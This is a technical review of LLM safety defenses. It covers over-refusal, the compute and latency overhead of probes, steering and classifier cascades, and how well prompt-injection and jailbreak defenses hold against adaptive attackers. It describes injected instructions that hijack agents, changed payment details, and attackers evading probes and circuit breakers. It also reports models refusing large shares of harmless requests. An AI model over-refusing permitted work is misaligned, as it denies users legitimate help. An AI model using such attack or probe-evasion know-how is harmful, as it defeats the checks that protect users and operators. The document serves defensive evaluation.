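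J is the refusal rate on dangerous requests minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses at random scores zero, however often it refuses. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3 percent of the requests about toxins and tightly regulated microbes, but it also refused 91.5 percent of those about human proteins, for a J of 0.04. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7 percent of the first group and 3.0 percent of the second, for a J of 0.79. Refusals of the human-protein requests rose from 33.3 percent in Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.6 percent in Opus 4.7. This brought no measurable gain in safety, because both versions refused every request in the most dangerous group.

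A weakness of J is that it gives equal weight to a percentage point of harmful requests and a percentage point of harmless ones. In the example with one million requests, a percentage point is one harmful request or about 10,000 harmless ones. Two defenses with the same J can therefore refuse very different numbers of harmless requests, and a company still has to decide how many false refusals it would accept to stop one harmful request.

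### The missing measurement

No one appears to have published a comparison that would settle how many false refusals these defenses cause. Such a study would use harmless requests from real traffic, sorted by subject and checked by people who work in each field, with a record of how common each subject is. Researchers would tune circuit breakers, gated steering and a probe to stop the same share of attacks, then run the same model on the requests with each defense and with none. They would report false refusals separately for nurses, chemists, security staff and everyone else, counting garbled answers and blocked requests as well as polite refusals.

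The sample would have to be much larger than 500. Measuring a 4 percent refusal rate to within one point takes about 1,500 requests for each subject. At a rate of 0.05 percent, researchers would need 20,000 harmless requests to see ten refusals. Few people outside the companies that run chatbots have that much suitable traffic. A company could run the comparison in the background, as Anthropic did with its probe, without refusing any requests.

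## What the defenses add in computation and delay

A defense that never refuses a harmless request can still make a service slower or more expensive to run. Papers on probes and steering usually call this overhead negligible, which is nearly always true of the number of operations. But users notice how long the first token takes to appear, and companies also care about memory use and throughput, the number of tokens per second that a server can generate for all its users together. A defense can make any of these worse even if it adds almost no operations.

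### Arithmetic per token

For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the largest Gemma 3 model has 25.6 billion parameters, plus 1.4 billion in the table that turns tokens into numbers, so the model needs about 54 billion operations per token.

Adding a vector to a hidden state of width d takes d additions at each layer. A linear probe on L layers takes 2Ld operations, one multiplication and one addition for each number in the hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations for Gemma 3 27B, but they use the wrong dimensions, 46 layers and a width of 4,096. The model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, according to *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), so the probe would need about 667,000. The mistake hardly matters, because even the higher figure is about 1/80,000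 of the model's own computation.

The same kind of rough calculation works for other defenses. These are estimates from the models' published sizes, not measurements.

| Added step | Guarded model | Operations per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector at every layer | Gemma 3 27B | 333,000 | 0.0006% |
| Linear probe on every layer | Gemma 3 27B | 667,000 | 0.0012% |
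| Null-space steering at one layer | Llama-3.1-8B | 34 million | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder's encoder at one layer | Phi-3 Mini | 151 million | 2% |
| Separate classifier with 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3 27B | 8 billion | 15% |

Null-space steering takes more computation than adding a vector because it multiplies each hidden state by a d × d matrix. The autoencoder takes even more because it has to compute all 24,576 features to find the 32 strongest, and the computation grows with the number of features. On a hidden state as wide as Gemma's, an encoder with 34 million features, the size of the largest one Templeton and colleagues trained, would need about 366 billion operations per token, nearly seven times as many as the model itself. Even if an autoencoder that large did less damage, most services couldn't afford to run it on every token.

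The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out attention to earlier tokens, which takes more computation as the conversation gets longer. A probe uses the same amount of computation on each token, so its share of the total is even smaller in long conversations.

### Classifiers and cascades

The most quoted overhead figure, 23.7 percent, is for classifiers that read text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported it for a pair built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one checking requests and one checking answers, which guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper applied estimated costs per token to a random sample of real traffic and assumed efficient software, so the figure measures computing costs, not delay. It does not cover the prototype that outsiders attacked for more than 3,000 hours, which used classifiers built from Sonnet itself and refused about 44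 percent of traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues compared later systems with their own rebuilt version of the original design. If the rebuilt version's overhead is set to 100, the overhead is 150 for a single classifier covering the whole exchange, 27.8 for a cascade of two text classifiers, and 3.5 for the cascade with a probe. The 40-fold reduction they report is relative to the single classifier, which has the highest overhead of the four. Relative to the rebuilt original, the reduction is about 29-fold.

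Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the newest system adds about 1 percent in computation. This is consistent with 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent, which is 0.8 percent, although the rebuilt version isn't exactly the system behind the 23.7 percent figure.

The probe accounts for only part of the 40-fold reduction in compute. The cascade of two text classifiers already used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, largely because of newer models and better software. The probe reduced compute by another factor of eight. If one reading by the Haiku 4.5 classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade without a probe took about 0.43 units. Its first classifier used about 0.33 units to read everything and passed on roughly 10 percent, which added 0.10. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 percent, for a total of about 0.055 units.

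Nearly all the remaining computation therefore goes to escalated requests, and the amount depends on where the company sets the probe's threshold. On stored exchanges about weapons, Cunningham and colleagues found a setting that used a hundredth of the computation needed to run the text classifier on everything and still protected better. In production, escalating 5.5 percent of requests uses about an eighteenth of the computation needed to run the classifier on all of them.

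Google's figures are similar. Kramár and colleagues say that monitoring every request with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service, while their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. Their cascade, in which a probe passes some requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. If all requests cost the same, the probe would be passing on 2 percent of them, but it passes on 8 percent in the setting the paper highlights. Either the two figures describe different settings or the probe passes on mostly short requests.

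*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the guarded model. Replacing such a classifier with a probe would therefore save only about 2 percent as much computation as the model itself uses. The large savings come from replacing much bigger classifiers.

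### Steering on a server

For null-space steering, Zhu and colleagues give these times per token, in milliseconds:

| | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-v1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 173.19 | 40.68 | 27.43 |
| Null-space steering | 173.57 | 40.68 | 27.66 |
| ECSO | 457.55 | 116.44 | 70.22 |
| JailGuard | 1,557.98 | 366.02 | 245.42 |

Steering seems to add less than 1 percent to a model's running time, but the comparison is weak. Zhu and colleagues report the same times for the undefended models and the two other defenses as *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) had already published, down to the hundredth of a millisecond. Separate runs are unlikely to match so closely, so Zhu and colleagues probably reused those times and measured only their own method, perhaps on different hardware. They also give an average of 8.43 milliseconds for null-space steering, but the three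 times in the table average 80.6 milliseconds.

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it measured steering inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The tests ran a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one Nvidia A6000 graphics card and added vectors of zeros, so the server did all the computation for steering without changing the length of the answers.

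| | First token, one request (ms) | Tokens/s, one request, short answers | Tokens/s, one request, long answers | Tokens/s, many requests, short answers | Tokens/s, many requests, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 45.3 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 47.1 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers | 51.0 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors at all layers | 53.5 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

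Adding a vector at one layer takes at most a few thousand operations, compared with about 3 billion for the model, yet it slowed a single request by 11 to 14 percent. On long answers, the time per token rose from 14.7 milliseconds to 17.1 with one steered layer and to 17.6 with all 28. Most of the delay probably comes from the software that intercepts the hidden states, which adds roughly the same delay however many layers are steered. Delay from the arithmetic would be about 28 times as large with 28 layers as with one.

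Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, found something similar on Nvidia's much faster B300. They attribute more than a millisecond per token to layers of software and general-purpose hardware, no matter how small the model is. They are designing a competing chip, so they have a reason to emphasize the B300's inefficiency, but a fixed delay per token would explain the pattern in EasySteer.

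A fixed delay matters less on a slower model. Steering one layer added 2.3 milliseconds per token on long answers, which would be under 5 percent for a model that needs 50 milliseconds per token. Slow software can also make the delay proportionally smaller, and at MiniGPT-4's 173 milliseconds per token, it would be about 1.3 percent.

Xu and colleagues emphasize that with three vectors at every layer, the server kept 81 to 91 percent of its throughput when handling many requests at once. A single short request, however, ran at only 66 percent of its normal speed.

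The choice of software can affect speed far more than the steering does. In a test that steered every layer and produced many long answers, the research libraries repeng and pyreft generated 317 and 653 tokens per second, while EasySteer generated 7,074. A paper that times its defense with and without steering in a research library may report a tiny overhead, even though a company would have to rebuild the method for its own server before using it.

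Probes also need access to the hidden states, so they may have a fixed software overhead too. Cunningham et al. and Kramár et al. both report the overhead of their probes in computation rather than milliseconds.

### Second passes and held-back text

Defenses that generate more than one response, such as ECSO and JailGuard, can add a lot of delay. ECSO converts the image into text so that the model's own safety training applies, and it took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long per token as no defense. JailGuard compares the answers to several altered copies of the request and took about nine times as long. Neither edits hidden states, but some defenses that do also need extra passes. REINS, for example, generates a hidden draft. At EasySteer's speed without steering, a 20-token draft would take 0.3 seconds, more than six times the usual wait for the first token, and REINS would still have to work out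 which features to edit.

A defense that reads the whole request before deciding whether to steer can either process the request again with steering on or steer only the tokens that come afterward, as Lee and colleagues do with their gate.

Gates that check answers create a different delay. Chatbots usually display text as the model generates it, and a gate can't retract what the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their answer classifier to give a score at every token. The later classifier for whole exchanges processes new tokens in batches. If a server generates 50 tokens per second and holds back each batch of 32 until the classifier has checked it, the user waits an extra 0.64 seconds for the first words, plus the time the check takes. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's results imply that a small guard model takes up to about 40 milliseconds per check on a B300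 GPU.

Showing the text immediately avoids the wait but can let harmful text through. During the attacks on the first Constitutional Classifiers, a software error sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One submission initially looked like a universal jailbreak because of this error.

### Cached prompts

A server stores the results for each token that attention will use when processing later tokens. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions or a long document, the server can process that text once and reuse the stored results. But steering the model while it processes the prompt changes these results at every layer after the steered one, so steered and unsteered requests can't share them.

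This can add a lot of computation even if the defense rarely steers. Suppose every request starts with the same 10,000 tokens and adds 100 new ones. With the shared part cached, the server processes 100 tokens per request. If 1 percent of requests need steering and can't use the cache, the average rises to 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,100 = 200 tokens per request, twice as many.

The server could keep a second, steered copy of a prompt's cached opening, but this takes more memory and works only if every steered request uses the same dose. Wang and colleagues avoid the need for a second copy by steering only newly written tokens, although in a longer conversation the steered answer becomes part of the next prompt. Always-on steering with a fixed dose needs only one copy, because the same opening always gets the same edit. Null-space steering also works this way, and rerouting needs no special handling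 once the new weights are in place.

The cache normally holds the inputs to later attention steps but not the hidden states that probes read, so a probe can't score the cached part of a prompt unless the server has saved the probe's earlier scores. The server only has to save one number for Anthropic's probe, the running average, while Google's selected probe requires the highest score so far and the readings for the last nine tokens.

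Saving the hidden states would take far more space. For a model with Gemma 3 27B's layers and width, those from a 900,000-token prompt would occupy about 600 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Kramár and colleagues' probes read only one layer, but the hidden states for their long training prompts still didn't fit in the processors' memory, which is why training on long prompts took so much more computation.

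### A fair latency test

A fair test would run the same model with and without the defense, on the same hardware and serving program, with the usual optimizations on. It would measure the time to the first *visible* token, the time between tokens, total throughput and memory per conversation. It would take these measurements with one user and with many, because sharing a chip changes both speed and cost. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa went from one user to 16 on the B300, total throughput rose more than fivefold, but each user waited three times as long for every token.

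Test requests should include long prompts, prompts with shared openings, and conversations of several turns. For a gated defense, the gate should trigger about as often as it does in real traffic, and a separate run should represent a service under attack. The results should include delays for the slowest 5 percent and 1 percent of requests as well as the median. If a cascade escalates 5.5 percent of requests, as Anthropic's does, the median can stay the same even if every escalated request takes several seconds longer.

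Researchers would also have to run the test twice, once with steering vectors of zeros and once with the real ones. The first run measures only the computation and delay that the software adds. In the second, steering may also change the length of the answers. A defense that turns 500-token answers into 20-token refusals will seem to add little computation or delay, so researchers would need to count how many of those refusals were wrong.

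## How much protection survives an adaptive attacker

Companies accept wrong answers, false refusals and delay from a defense because it stops attacks. But most of the protection figures so far come from static attacks, which don't adapt to the defense, so it may protect much less in use than in testing while causing users the same problems.

### What attackers can see and change

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

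- Some attackers can only send prompts and read the answers.
- Others also see the probabilities that the model gives to possible tokens.
- Attackers with full access have the weights. They can watch the hidden states and compute how a change in the prompt would change them.

Steering and gates are steps that a model's operator adds, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Rerouting is part of the weights, so it stays with a downloaded model, at least until someone trains the model further.

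Prompt injection is different because the attacker isn't the user. Someone who hides instructions on a web page can't switch off a defense that runs on a company's server. But if the company uses an open model, the attacker can test attacks on a copy of it.

Nasr and colleagues also assume that attackers know how the defense works and have plenty of computing power. Computer security researchers usually assume this, because testing against a weak attacker can make a defense look stronger than it is.

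Blocking old attacks is weak evidence of protection, since defenders have often trained on those attacks or similar ones. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write the same output with or without an injected instruction. Stored attacks from one benchmark then succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, but an attacker model they trained against the defended model succeeded in 94.4 percent of test cases, with eight tries at each. Eight independent tries at 2.5 percent would succeed in about 18 percent of cases, so most of the increase came from adapting the attack.

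### How CounterSteer works

CounterSteer, a steering defense from September 2026, protects AI agents against prompt injection. For example, an agent might open an email that tells it to forward the user's files to a stranger. CounterSteer tries to stop the model from obeying such text while letting it use the text as information.

The method needs a separate direction for each model, which a five-step recipe finds:

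1. Run the model on pairs of episodes that differ only in whether it follows an embedded instruction, and record the hidden states.
2. Compute candidate directions from the differences between the averages.
3. Rank the candidates by how well they carry over to a style of attack left out of the calculation.
4. Check causation. Subtracting the direction should make attacks fail more often, and adding it should make them succeed more often.
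5. Check capability. The model must still carry out the user's task, so a direction can't pass by making the model do nothing.

The causal check matters because a direction can distinguish attacks from harmless text without controlling what the model does. One candidate direction on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, separated the two cleanly, but steering along it left attack success unchanged at about 30 percent. The direction chosen for Llama-3.1-8B passed the check easily, since reversing the edit raised attack success from 13.5 to 55.8 percent.

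At selected layers, CounterSteer subtracts the direction d from a hidden state h and then restores the original length:

h' = ‖h‖ (h − αd) / ‖h − αd‖

Subtracting a dose of 2 along d = (0.6, 0.8) from h = (3, 1) gives (1.8, −0.6), and restoring the original length gives (3, −1). The reading along d falls from 2.6 to 1. Keeping the length constant keeps the hidden state in proportion to what later layers add to it, but it doesn't prevent side effects. Here, the reading along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) rises from 1.8 to 3.

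The same dose turns a longer hidden state by a smaller angle, so attackers might try to weaken the edit by using text that produces longer hidden states. The developer tried this on gpt-oss-20b, but the length increased by far less than needed.

CounterSteer edits all tokens that come from tools, such as web pages, emails and search results, whether or not they are harmful, and edits no others. The server already identifies these tokens, so the defense doesn't need a gate to detect dangerous text, and attackers have no gate to fool. A request that involves no tools gets exactly the answer that the undefended model would give. But a user who pastes a poisoned web page into the chat gets no protection, because the user's own messages aren't edited.

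All the editing happens during prefill. On gpt-oss-20b, prefill took 0.181 seconds with the edit and 0.182 without it, and the model generated 13.5 tokens per second either way. That is slow enough to hide a small fixed delay of the kind that EasySteer showed on a faster server.

### What CounterSteer costs

The main test used 180 static attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking, travel and office work. Benign utility was measured on the benchmark's ordinary tasks.

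| Model | Attack success, undefended (%) | With CounterSteer (%) | Benign utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

The differences in benign utility mean little, because each model had only about 56 ordinary tasks. Gemma completed four fewer tasks with the defense, which could be chance. Llama completed only about a quarter of the tasks even without the defense, so its 100 percent retention is weak evidence that the defense preserves utility.

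The figure for gpt-oss-20b also depends on how strict the grading is. The grading used for it, both with and without the defense, accepts answers that differ from the expected text only in the type of space or dash. Under the benchmark's original grading, benign utility is 85.2 percent. Most people wouldn't notice an unusual space, but it would make an exact text comparison fail.

Performance drops more when the model has to reason about the edited text itself. The developer put ordinary test questions inside tool results and ran gpt-oss-20b on them. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 91.2 percent, but MMLU fell from 81.0 to 70.2 percent, and the IFEval instruction-following score fell from 67.2 to 52.0. Agents rarely receive exam questions from a tool, but they often have to compare the options on a web page. On AgentDyn, a harder set of agent tasks, GLM-4.5-Air kept 78.8 percent of its benign utility,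 compared with 100 percent on AgentDojo.

Some of this damage probably comes from the size of the edit rather than its direction. In an earlier run on gpt-oss-20b, edits of the same size in two random directions reduced benign utility by 22 and 27 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for the real direction. These differences could be due to chance, but the random directions clearly did no less damage. The developer concludes that a smaller edit would preserve more utility than a better direction would.

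A higher dose gives more protection, but even a small increase can make the model much less useful on benign tasks. In one series of runs on Qwen3-30B, raising the dose by a sixth cut attack success from 9.4 to 3.3 percent but increased the loss of benign utility from 5.4 to 19.6 points.

### An attacker that rewrites its text

AutoDojo, an automated attacker, tries an injection on the defended agent, checks whether it worked, and rewrites it for up to six rounds. Without a defense, it succeeded 67.3 percent of the time against gpt-oss-20b and 73.0 percent against Qwen3-30B. CounterSteer cut those rates to 17.5 and 18.8 percent, about a quarter of the original rates. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 37.7 to 30.7 percent. Gemma and GLM were not tested against adaptive attacks.

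The developer also ran the other defenses in the table on gpt-oss-20b. AGRI uses a probe to decide when to insert a warning into the model's reasoning, and CachePrune removes parts of the stored results that attention uses. PIGuard, PromptGuard-2 and the DeBERTa filter are text classifiers that delete suspicious tool results. SecAlign retrains the model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions, and spotlighting marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it. CounterSteer's figures differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run.

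| Defense | Static attack success (%) | Adaptive attack success (%) | Benign utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 67.3 | 100.0 |
| CounterSteer | 9.1 | 17.5 | 90.6 |
| AGRI | 6.2 | 14.3 | 78.0 |
| SecAlign | – | 16.0 | 90.4 |
| PIGuard | 1.1 | 16.6 | 58.2 |
| DeBERTa filter | 3.4 | 14.6 | 47.2 |
| CachePrune | 21.6 | 30.5 | 88.7 |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
| Spotlighting | 42.0 | 58.5 | 92.5 |

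The two attack columns use different cases, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. They still show how much static results can exaggerate the differences between defenses. PIGuard looks eight times as strong as CounterSteer in the first column and about equally strong in the second.

On gpt-oss-20b, the defenses that beat CounterSteer in the static test without retraining the model lost between 22 and 89 percent of benign utility. AGRI lost the least, and a filter that removes most of the agent's tools lost the most. The filter stopped every attack but left the agent able to do only 11 percent of its ordinary work. PIGuard deleted more than half of the harmless tool results. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task 72 percent of the time with CounterSteer, 55 percent with no defense, and 11 percent with PIGuard.

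Other defenses match or beat CounterSteer on some measures. On gpt-oss-20b, SecAlign gave about the same protection with about the same loss of utility, though it requires retraining. On Llama, PIGuard stopped more static attacks than CounterSteer and lost only about 8 percent of benign utility. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI lost no benign utility, but adaptive attacks on it succeeded 41.1 percent of the time, more than twice as often as against CounterSteer.

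The developer of CounterSteer ran all these tests, including those of rival defenses, and had to rebuild AGRI and CachePrune for the comparison. Some precautions make the results more trustworthy than usual. For example, the developer tried each chosen configuration only once on the held-out test cases. An alternative version looked better on the development cases, where it halved one attack's success rate, but the developer rejected it because it did worse on the held-out cases.

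The attacks were fairly limited. They had only six rounds of rewriting, and about 84 percent of AutoDojo's success against CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b came from its starting texts. The developer also replayed 2,052 attacks that people had written for a public challenge. These succeeded 128 times on the undefended gpt-oss-20b and never with CounterSteer, but this was a static test because they were written against other models and defenses.

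Attackers with full access to gpt-oss-20b and the exact edit succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. That is encouraging, but Nasr and colleagues consider current attacks of this type unreliable, so the low success rate may partly reflect a weak attack.

### Changing the details of a legitimate action

CounterSteer only partly resists parameter manipulation, in which the attacker changes the details of an action the user requested, such as the account a bill is paid into. The developer gave an automated search 24 tries at each of 18 such cases. The search succeeded at least once in 13 of them, compared with all 18 on the undefended model. For attacks that try to trigger a new action, it succeeded against CounterSteer in only 3 of 18 cases.

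CounterSteer cut the per-try success rate of parameter manipulation from 70.8 to 30.3 percent. Five cases withstood all 24 tries, which would be very unlikely at that rate if all cases were equally hard and the tries were independent. The defense evidently protects some tasks well and others hardly at all.

The model seems to decide whether to adopt a false detail during its reasoning, after the tokens that CounterSteer edits, which may explain why those edits didn't significantly help. Probes on the hidden states of the injected text scored only 0.53 at predicting whether the model would adopt the detail, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similar probes scored between 0.82 and 0.90 when the model was writing the detail into its action. Steering the model while it wrote didn't significantly help either.

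SecAlign did much better here: only one attack in 18 succeeded, although its training had included the same styles of attack. The developer suggests combining CounterSteer with a check outside the model that accepts an account number or address only if it came from the user or a source the user named.

CounterSteer can also fail when the user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. In the main AgentDojo test on gpt-oss-20b, all 14 attacks that still succeeded were of this kind, and none of the other 141 cases did. The defense can't fully solve this problem because the user has asked the model to obey the document.

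### Training the protection into the model

Activation Consistency Training builds protection into the weights. Irpan, Turner and colleagues introduced it as a jailbreak defense in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), and Shah and colleagues adapted it to reasoning models and prompt injection in May 2026. The method takes a plain harmful request and a disguised version of the same request, and trains the model to process both in the same way:

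L = Σ ‖h_new(disguised) − h_original(plain)‖²

The loss sums the squared differences between the two prompts' hidden states at every layer, but only over the last few tokens that both prompts share, usually about six markers that end the user's message and open the model's answer. If the plain request has the hidden state (1, 2) at one of these positions and the disguised one has (3, 1), the loss there is 4 + 1 = 5. A second term keeps hidden states on ordinary prompts close to their original values.

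This method pulls the hidden states of a disguised request toward those of the plain request, which the model already refuses, whereas rerouting pushes harmful hidden states away from their original values. For prompt injection, the plain version is the same task without the injected instruction, so the model learns to respond as if the instruction weren't there.

Shah and colleagues trained separate versions against jailbreaks and injections, then trained a new attacker model against each. An attack counts as successful if any try worked, with up to 40 tries for jailbreaks and 8 for injections. All figures are percentages.

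| Model | Jailbreak success: before | Jailbreak success: after | Injection success: before | Injection success: after | MMLU: before | MMLU: after jailbreak training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 | 96.3 | 59.3 | 80.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 33 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
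| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 90.9 | 49.5 | 75.9 | 70.1 |

The jailbreak results are unusually strong for an adaptive test. All five models also refused at least 98 percent of the time when their reasoning was replaced with reasoning that favored compliance. Protection against prompt injections was much weaker, and Gemma had almost none.

The training lowered MMLU scores by about 3 to 8 points, while Muhamed and colleagues found a drop of at most 0.7 points for circuit breakers. A model trained this way also scores lower on requests that involve no attack and no tools, whereas CounterSteer has no effect on such requests.

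Both methods were tested on gpt-oss-20b, but the 37 percent here and the 17.5 percent for CounterSteer are not comparable. Shah and colleagues tested single exchanges in which the attacker tried to make the answer start with a certain word, while AutoDojo attacked agents that used tools over several steps.

Shah and colleagues measured false refusals for a steering direction extracted from the training's effect on hidden states, but not for the trained models themselves. With a moderate dose of this direction added, the original Qwen3-8B refused 61 percent of jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. At twice the dose, it refused every jailbreak but also 21 percent of harmless prompts. On Qwen3-1.7B, the dose that stopped nearly all jailbreaks also made the model refuse 56 percent of harmless prompts.

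The trained models may behave better than that, since training can do more than add one direction. But the harmless training prompts were ordinary instructions and didn't deliberately include requests that only sound dangerous. Circuit breakers trained without such requests refused many borderline ones, so the obvious missing test is XSTest or OR-Bench.

### Defenses that later attacks broke

Researchers have repeatedly broken defenses that looked strong when they were published. Schwinn and Geisler (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024) got both released circuit-breaker models to comply with every harmful request in their tests, using a level of access that matters mostly for open models. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, 2024) found that attackers who optimize against a probe can often evade it completely and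 still get harmful answers. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses, including circuit breakers, with success rates above 90 percent against most of them.

These results rule out the strongest reading of the original circuit-breaker paper, that diverting harmful hidden states stops attacks in general. They don't show how much effort a typical attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues explicitly set that question aside, since they wanted to know only whether a defense can be broken.

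### Whether partial protection is worth its cost

A defense that fails against an attacker with enough time and money can still be worth having if it stops casual attackers and slows down the rest. Nasr and colleagues say this about text filters, which they call "a useful—but limited" part of a broader defense. Bailey and colleagues found that good probes, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, caught at least 90 percent of jailbreaks of most types when the attackers had not tried to evade the probes.

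Evading a defense can also make a model's output less useful to the attacker. When Bailey and colleagues made a model write database queries without alerting a probe, it wrote incorrect queries more often. If the same holds for other difficult tasks, attackers who evade the defense may get worse answers, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous or expensive. Some defenses also hold up for a long time, as Anthropic's cascade did against paid attackers.

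The argument against partial protection is that attackers only have to find a working method once and can then reuse or share it, while users get a less capable or less helpful model on every request the defense affects. This continues after a working attack has become public, when the defense may be stopping very little.

Suppose an agent receives one million tasks that it would complete without a defense, and one in a thousand contains an injection. Taking CounterSteer's figures for gpt-oss-20b at face value, the agent would fail about 56,000 tasks because of the edit to its hidden states. The defense would prevent about 500 hijacks, since it reduces adaptive attack success from 67.3 to 17.5 percent. The agent would therefore fail about 110 tasks for each hijack prevented, or about 11 if one task in a hundred contained an injection. Failing 110 tasks per hijack prevented might be acceptable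 for an agent that can transfer money, but even 11 might be too many for one that only summarizes news.

How much a partial defense helps also depends on the kind of harm. Halving the number of successful fraud or spam attacks roughly halves the damage. For biological weapons, the main worry is a few determined people, who are also the most likely to get past a partial defense. A defense that stops most attempts may therefore barely reduce the risk unless it also makes the remaining attempts take much longer or gives the company time to notice them. Probes have an advantage here because they can alert the company to an attack, whereas a steering edit without a gate gives no sign of one.

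A weak defense can do harm if people trust it. A company that believes its agent is safe from prompt injection may let it read strangers' emails and make payments without approval. That company could suffer more damage than one that gave an undefended agent fewer permissions.

### Matching cost and robustness in one test

To find out whether the protection outweighs the drawbacks, researchers would have to measure both on the same models and tasks, with attackers who know the defense. They would test each defense at several strengths, because almost any method can look secure, or seem to preserve utility, at a single setting. For each strength, they would report utility on benign tasks, false refusals, added delay and attack success.

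*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can avoid following an injected instruction. The model can treat the instruction as data, or it can ignore the whole passage, including information the user needs. Ordinary tests give both the same score. The paper finds that models often become safer by ignoring more, and it recommends judging a defense by what the particular task requires. Its tests used only fixed attacks, so they don't show how the two outcomes change when attackers adapt.

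Attackers should get the same budget against every defense, and researchers should report success after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries instead of one final rate. This would show how much work a defense adds even if it eventually fails. The tests should cover each level of access a real attacker might have. They should also include human attackers. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers as a group succeeded in every selected scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

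The samples would have to be much larger than those in current studies. AutoDojo's results rest on 36 combinations of task and attack for each model, too few to separate AGRI's 14.3 percent from CounterSteer's 17.5. Reliably distinguishing 14 percent from 18 would take about 1,300 independent attack cases for each defense. A team with no defense of its own should run the comparison and put equal effort into tuning every method. The comparison should also include the undefended model with fewer permissions, because limiting what an agent can do might prevent as much damage with less loss of capability and helpfulness.
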